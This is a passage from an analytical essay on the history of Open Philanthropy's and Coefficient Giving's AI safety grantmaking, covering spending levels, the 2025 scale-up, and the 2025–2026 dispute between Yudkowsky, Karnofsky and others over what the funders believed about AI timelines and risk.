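Most of the other regrets insiders have expressed are about something other than the size of the grants. Tallinn's is about how he directed his money. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, hoping to displace investors who didn't care about safety and steer the technology himself. "Plan A failed," he said in 2023, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. He saw a gap between people's private worries and their public reluctance to act on them. Investing more under the same plan would have done little to close that gap.

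Cotra's criticism is the only one of these that explicitly covers the years before 2020. She told 80,000 Hours that most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 seemed to depend on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She found this reasonable, since an organisation that spends months forming its own view of a research field may still end up uncertain and fund a range of approaches. But she wanted an account of what problem each line of research was supposed to solve and why it might succeed. This, too, is closer to the direction claim than to the amount claim. If funders had spent a larger budget the same way, they would have supported more good researchers but still not known which problems most needed them.

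Berger has expressed some regret about his beliefs. In his 2026 letter he recalls that at first he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For the last few years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it hadn't, and he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been. He doesn't connect this with the slow spending, but he was running the organisation in 2023 and 2024, so his expectations may have contributed to it. They can't explain much about the spending in 2016, when Karnofsky was in charge of the AI work.

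Others have defended the record, including Karnofsky in a December 2025 reply to Yudkowsky. Moskovitz has defended the OpenAI grant, and considers it a misunderstanding to think OpenAI might not have existed without it. He says Karnofsky used his seat on OpenAI's board to make room for concerns about safety and governance, though he admits it is hard to show what difference any one director makes.

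Muehlhauser, who makes grants for AI governance, has denied that a lack of money was holding back policy work on the political right. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to fund. He acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right donor for some of this work, and said his team had found other donors for it. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy never met most of the people who could do such work, because of choices it and Good Ventures had made. Muehlhauser and the reader disagree about how to interpret a search that finds little, and the same disagreement is a large part of the dispute about 2016.

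### The scale-up since 2025

Technical research was something of a test, because Favaloro's team had found so few missed opportunities there when it first looked. He hired several junior grantmakers, and in early 2025 the new team published a detailed call for proposals, with at least $40 million to spend over the following months. By the end of the year, Open Philanthropy had made more than 200 technical grants, worth $157 million.

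The call evidently turned up much more to fund than the earlier search had. Coefficient Giving says the call helped it more than triple its technical giving, and that it simplified its approval process for the call so that the team could move faster. This is good evidence that it could have spent more in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2017, when the field was far smaller and had no capable language models to study. The closest early equivalent, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, produced fewer very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy's staff had expected.

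The wider figures in this table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026.

| Year | Technical research ($ million) | Technical research, security and field-building ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 46 | 168 |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 |
| 2026 | no figure yet | over 1,000 (expected) |

The $46 million for 2024 is slightly lower than Berger's original estimate. If both columns count technical grants in the same way, technical research's share of the wider total rose from 27% to 45% in a single year, while spending on everything else grew by about 60%. The extra money therefore went disproportionately to the work Berger said he had neglected.

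In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to create new organisations takes a lot of staff time. By September Coefficient Giving expected to commit almost three times as much as in 2025, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant exceeds the total of Open Philanthropy's main AI grants from 2015 to 2020. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

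Decisions have also become much quicker. In 2016, Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

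Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit, although its commitments are set to be about six times what they were two years earlier. It has hired more people, and each of them can handle more money because it now makes larger grants and investigates them more briefly. Open Philanthropy could have done some of this in 2017 for grantees it already trusted, such as Russell's centre at Berkeley. Whether that would have been wise depends partly on how the 2026 grants turn out, and it is too early to tell. Mistakes on larger grants will cost more, and quick investigations will probably miss some of them.

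The increase is only partly a response to past mistakes in AI. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026). On those figures, AI would receive roughly half, compared with about 12% in 2017–2019. But funding for global health is growing quickly too. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to the charities that GiveWell recommends (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Both organisations expect many new donors in the coming years and want to prepare projects for them to fund.

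Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to AI safety. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. That argument would also have supported larger grants in 2016 to any group with room to grow, but there were far fewer such groups then.

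## 2025–2026: The dispute over what the funders believed

Berger's admission was about how fast Open Philanthropy spent money, whereas Yudkowsky criticized its beliefs. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, particularly at Oxford, had been wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone. He thought they had reasoned badly, let these views determine funding, and publicly promoted them over sounder ones.

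### The charge

According to Yudkowsky, before ChatGPT the funders put the median date for artificial general intelligence about 30 years away or more, and the chance of ruin at 10% or less. He cited two reports by Open Philanthropy staff, the first of which was Cotra's forecast from biological anchors, for the date. The second, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the risk at about 5%, which Yudkowsky blamed on a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". This is the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps, guessing the probability of each and multiplying the guesses. Six steps that each seem 60% likely multiply to less than 5%. But if the first few steps turn out to be true, the later ones are often more likely than they seemed, so the product is too low.

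Yudkowsky also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were typical of the organization's outlook, and that MIRI should expect it to decide MIRI's funding on that basis.

He described himself as an outsider and asked insiders to correct him. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled large sums before ChatGPT, or whether Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff could argue for these views freely, or had posted them on a forum, would not impress him, since an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting on it. A public statement that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 would not impress him either. He compared such a statement to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing, just as people start to think about the lifeboats, that by his own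 analysis the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

The comparison is unfair to a funder that acts on the 10%. Such a funder can spend most of its AI money preparing for early arrival, whatever date its staff consider most likely. Much of the dispute is about whether Open Philanthropy did this.

Yudkowsky's charge is mainly a belief claim. It is also partly a direction claim, because he thinks the funders' wrong beliefs led them to fund the wrong papers. He doesn't argue that the grants were too small, so Berger's admission does little to confirm the charge, and evidence that the funders spent generously would do little to refute it.

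### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, conceded part of the charge. He had published a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. He now thinks it is more likely than not by about 2031, and he allows that his old timelines may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he said he knew of very few people who had contradicted him at the time with comparably specific forecasts that now look better. He credited one, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

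Karnofsky's main defence was that people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts. A trader can decide whether to buy a share and how to protect himself against losses without a full set of probabilities for its future price. Karnofsky said a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was "plenty to motivate urgent action", and a big bet compared with what most people assumed. He said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three, and whether it was doing those things.

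He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made his decisions worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some seemed to measure success by the amount paid out.

The planning he describes is close to what Yudkowsky asked for, but Karnofsky named no grant that came out of it. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is an example. Open Philanthropy justified it partly with a short-timeline scenario, citing the influence OpenAI would have if transformative AI came within 20 years. This is strong evidence against the part of the charge about timelines, but it is awkward for the defence because critics of the funders' direction regret that grant more than any other.

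A commenter found a post from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, in which Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Karnofsky confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period. Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI work, had therefore publicly rejected the low estimate that Yudkowsky attributes to his organisation. But he committed himself to very little by giving such a wide range, and the range is hard to reconcile with his rough impression in 2016 that a catastrophic accident was not very likely.

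Karnofsky has a personal stake in how people judge these decisions. He has since joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* mentions, and has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in the company, as well as equity in OpenAI. That calls for more caution about his view that the policy worked out well than about his memory of what he believed.

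### Which futures the grants were for

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's question. He said that many Open Philanthropy staff had thought AI was less than 30 years away and the risk was above 10%. He said many had also thought they could do more good in futures where AI came soon and was dangerous, so they concentrated on those. His impression was that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at such futures. He thought the staff would have made very different grants if they had chosen them on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and the risk was under 10%.

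For timelines, Shlegeris could cite Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would have been a lower priority without the 20-year forecast. He acknowledged that he had presented no such evidence about the risk. He isn't a disinterested witness, since Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $20 million by the end of 2022. But he had thought Carlsmith's paper, which came from the funders' circle, was silly when it came out. He believed that most people making AI grants at Open Philanthropy had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did.

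Yudkowsky did not accept Shlegeris's evidence as an answer. He replied that whether preparing for an early disaster excused Open Philanthropy depended on what would have happened without the organization. He doubted that it had made people take the danger more seriously. He thought only ChatGPT had done that, and that Open Philanthropy's influence afterwards was strongly harmful. Shlegeris said that in that case his claims apparently weren't the crux, and he was right. Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money, but his reply was about whether Open Philanthropy had made the world better, which is much harder to find out.

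Rohin Shah, who had worked at Russell's Berkeley centre when Open Philanthropy was funding it, agreed with Shlegeris that the organisation's estimates had made little difference to its grants for technical research. He argued that people nearly always prefer to act on shorter timelines and higher risks because those futures are easier to influence. He also recalled that someone from Open Philanthropy had once refused to give people at the centre an opinion on a question, for fear that they would adjust their views to match the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued about it.

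### MIRI and Oxford

Yudkowsky's recollection about MIRI is his most specific evidence that long timelines determined funding, but it doesn't fit Open Philanthropy's account of its first grant to the institute. In 2016 the advisers thought MIRI's research especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, so short timelines counted against MIRI. Reputation mattered too, and one commenter had heard that academics the staff consulted regarded MIRI as cranks. MIRI's largest grant from Open Philanthropy came in 2020, the year Cotra finished her draft. The remark Yudkowsky remembers may still have been true of the next couple of years.

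The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill discussed Oxford's past views in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In 2017 Ord had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing the probability of artificial general intelligence by each future year, without seeing one another's curves. The median dates for eight people, including Ord, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was 17 years away at the time. MacAskill said that his own timelines had been wrong but that people shouldn't take him to speak for Oxford. He also recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff expected AI in 10 to 20 years at the time.

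Ord's exercise is good evidence because the participants wrote down their views long before the dispute. It largely disproves the claim about timelines at Oxford, at least for that institute. It doesn't disprove the claim about risk, since Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is the threshold Yudkowsky set. The institute also mostly received grants rather than making them, so its staff's beliefs are weak evidence of what the people who controlled the money believed.

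### Evidence for the charge

Shah, who had some inside knowledge, conceded that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median timeline of roughly 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who otherwise defended the funders, thought Yudkowsky overstated things but was right about the direction in which their beliefs differed from his own. So Yudkowsky described the organisation's central estimates fairly well, even if some staff disagreed with them.

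Some evidence suggests that private views were more alarming than public ones. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this secret, because they feared that others would decide AI was important to get involved in without also deciding it was dangerous. This is one person's memory and nobody else can check it, though it fits MacAskill's recollection. If it is accurate, it weakens the claim that the funders held only mistaken views. It also supports the claim about promotion, because outsiders, including grant applicants, had only the longer published timelines to go on.

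Open Philanthropy had some influence on opinion, even though Cotra had asked readers not to treat her draft report as an institutional view. Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, expected the 169-page report to affect millions of dollars in funding, and Shah agreed that some communities had deferred a good deal to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also relied on the report in his public writing about AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he had told Yudkowsky that its value was in setting bounds and that most of the criticism addressed assumptions it did not make.

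The claim Karnofsky promoted most, though, was that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. *Where AI forecasting stands today* admits that no robust consensus of experts supported this. Open Philanthropy was arguing for earlier dates than most people believed but later ones than Yudkowsky did, and he thinks its respectability made his warnings easier to ignore.

Open Philanthropy staff were also working on a forecast with shorter timelines before ChatGPT was released. Tom Davidson's report on how AI could speed up its own development came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who helped build the report's model confirmed that the basic argument was in place by December 2021. Shah thought Open Philanthropy had published the report as soon as its usual reviews allowed. The report came too late to count as promoting shorter timelines before ChatGPT, but its history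 weakens any suspicion that the funder suppressed such work until it became respectable.

### Whether grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear

Yudkowsky suspected that the people Open Philanthropy paid had come to reflect its beliefs, partly because it chose people who already agreed with it and partly because researchers knew where their money came from. He gave forecasters as an example. A 2022 tournament had asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, about the future of AI. Yudkowsky said they had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach the gold-medal standard that year.

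Another commenter looked up the results and found that the superforecasters had given it at least 5%. They had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted much faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted sceptical disagreement, but he accepted that he should consider it somewhat more likely that they were honestly wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's early advisers, had used Open Philanthropy's money to commission other forecasts, which were also far too low.

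Yudkowsky's second example was Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays challenging its views on AI. He said that all the prize money had predictably gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. In the discussion of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, someone speaking for the organisers had explained that the winners had not moved the judges' views much, and that the best challenges would naturally be more sceptical than the staff. This only partly answers him, because an essay arguing that ruin was likely would also have challenged a funder that put it near 10%. But the contest took place after ChatGPT's release, and a prize for a good argument is weak evidence about which beliefs determined the grants.

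Shah's story about the Berkeley centre shows that Open Philanthropy knew grantees might adapt and tried to prevent it. Nobody in the discussion could show how well that worked, and researchers who wanted money could read Cotra's report even if a visitor didn't answer their questions.

### Whether the forecasts were bad

Yudkowsky assumes the old forecasts were poor, and Karnofsky partly agrees. Others objected that it was too early to say. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had been forecasting software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before, or 20–30% a year. His own median for that is still around 2045. Very capable AI could exist for some years before the economy grew that fast, so Cotra's median of 2050 might prove less wrong than it looks.

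Yudkowsky's own record is harder to score. In 2017 he made a half-serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a remark he posted in December 2022 implied a date around 2028. One commenter thought these implied predictions would prove more accurate than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy on its own arrived before 2037, and less accurate if it arrived later. Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra neither of them knew the timing, and had called her dates too late only when pressed for a direction.

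That was correct, but it would have been hard for a grantmaker to use because it gave no date to plan for. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* also argues that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. Open Philanthropy therefore had reason not to simply adopt his views, though it could have given more weight to Kokotajlo, whose median was around 2030.

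### Whether good grants can rest on a bad forecast

Suppose a donor can pay for work that helps only if AI comes within 20 years, or for work that helps only if it comes later. Suppose also that a dollar does *k* times as much good in the early case, perhaps because fewer people are preparing for it. If *p* is the chance of early AI, the donor should choose the work for early AI whenever

*pk* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

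If *k* is 10, the threshold is about 9%, so a donor who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should make the same choice. If *k* is 3, the threshold is 25% and the two donors should choose differently. Shlegeris and Shah are in effect saying that *k* was large. They may be right, but that is another estimate by the same people, and nobody has measured *k*.

Even if *k* were large, the forecast would still affect how much the funders should have spent. In the earlier two-period example, the best share of the fund to spend at once was 20% if the chance of early AI was 10%, and 100% if the chance was 50%. Karnofsky's range of 10–50% was enough to justify urgent action, as he says, but it was compatible with spending a fifth of the money or all of it. His defence therefore supports the funders' choice of grants better than it supports the total amount they spent.

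A funder who puts the chance of ruin from AI at 5% and another who puts it at 50% might well pick the same alignment researchers. But if a grant cuts the risk by the same proportion for both, the second funder should value it ten times as highly as the first does, relative to malaria nets, and would find it hard to explain giving AI only about 12% of the total. The second funder should also worry more about paying a company to build advanced AI.

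A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee better grants either. MacAskill recalls that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers argued for five-year timelines. He thinks they were remarkably right that scaling up AI systems would drive progress, but that their date was obviously too early. A donor who believed them might have refused to pay for doctorates, and so failed to fund people who would have been useful by 2022.

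This supports Karnofsky's point that acting on shorter timelines could have made things worse. His own example is less convincing. He says the people with the shortest timelines wanted more alignment research and less policy work. But the main technical grants outside OpenAI provided only about $3–4 million a year from 2017 to 2019, so Open Philanthropy could have funded more alignment research without cutting policy work.

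### Too little advocacy

Other critics think funders spent too much on research of any kind and too little on political campaigning. In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that tried to persuade Congress to regulate AI, estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced a dozen good proposals, but hardly anyone was drafting them as bills or pressing legislators to pass them.

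He blamed this partly on who chose the grants. On the AI safety teams of the five largest institutional funders, he counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and he found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. The teams made most of their decisions on governance without written criteria. When he was building up his group, donors never told him how many meetings with officials or changes to bills they expected for their money. If they had, he might have aimed for those results or turned the money down.

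He had run an organisation that needed these donors, and he did the sorting into thinkers and advocates himself. His figures also describe 2025. Before 2020, Open Philanthropy's main grants included a large one for advising officials but none for public campaigning. Shah doesn't recall many projects of that kind being ready to fund even in 2020, so a donor would have had to start them, at a time when Karnofsky feared that publicity would bring premature regulation.

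Some critics go further and say that Open Philanthropy discouraged people it considered too inexperienced or too controversial from explaining the risks plainly to policymakers. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that colleagues had been excited about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 public statement on extinction risk and had spent time finding more signatories. Both accounts could be true, since a funder may welcome a brief warning signed by eminent scientists and still not trust inexperienced or controversial people to brief policymakers.

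The funders' beliefs probably affected advocacy more than they affected research. An alignment researcher can usefully study a disaster that the funder considers 10% likely, but a campaigner who tells Congress that AI will probably kill everyone needs a backer who agrees, or who at least doesn't mind being associated with the claim. For advocacy, then, the argument that the grants targeted dangerous futures anyway is a weaker defence against Yudkowsky's charge.

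### The argument in 2026

The dispute resumed in 2026, this time about honesty. Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists, especially a group around Amodei and Open Philanthropy, of saying what seemed strategic instead of what they thought. He argued that society can't make sense of a danger if many of the experts are playing political games. Alexander answered that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, AI development would probably pause. He added that MIRI had itself introduced DeepMind to its funders and helped interest Musk and Altman in AI.

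Another participant, who talks regularly with the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy in 2022, thought Bensinger had confused them with Anthropic's leaders. He said that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, while the former Open Philanthropy staff generally put it higher and had been worried enough to study the problem in detail for years. He added that they had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. The distinction matters for judging the grants because critics often assume everyone in these circles believes the same things.

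Some people still think AI receives too much money. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that neglect of the problem can't by itself justify every attempt to solve it, because some attempts work against each other. Donors funded both a charity that became a commercial AI developer and lobbyists who want to pause AI. The commenter thinks both could have been mistakes but finds it implausible that both were good causes, and says this probably applies even more strongly if advanced AI really is close.
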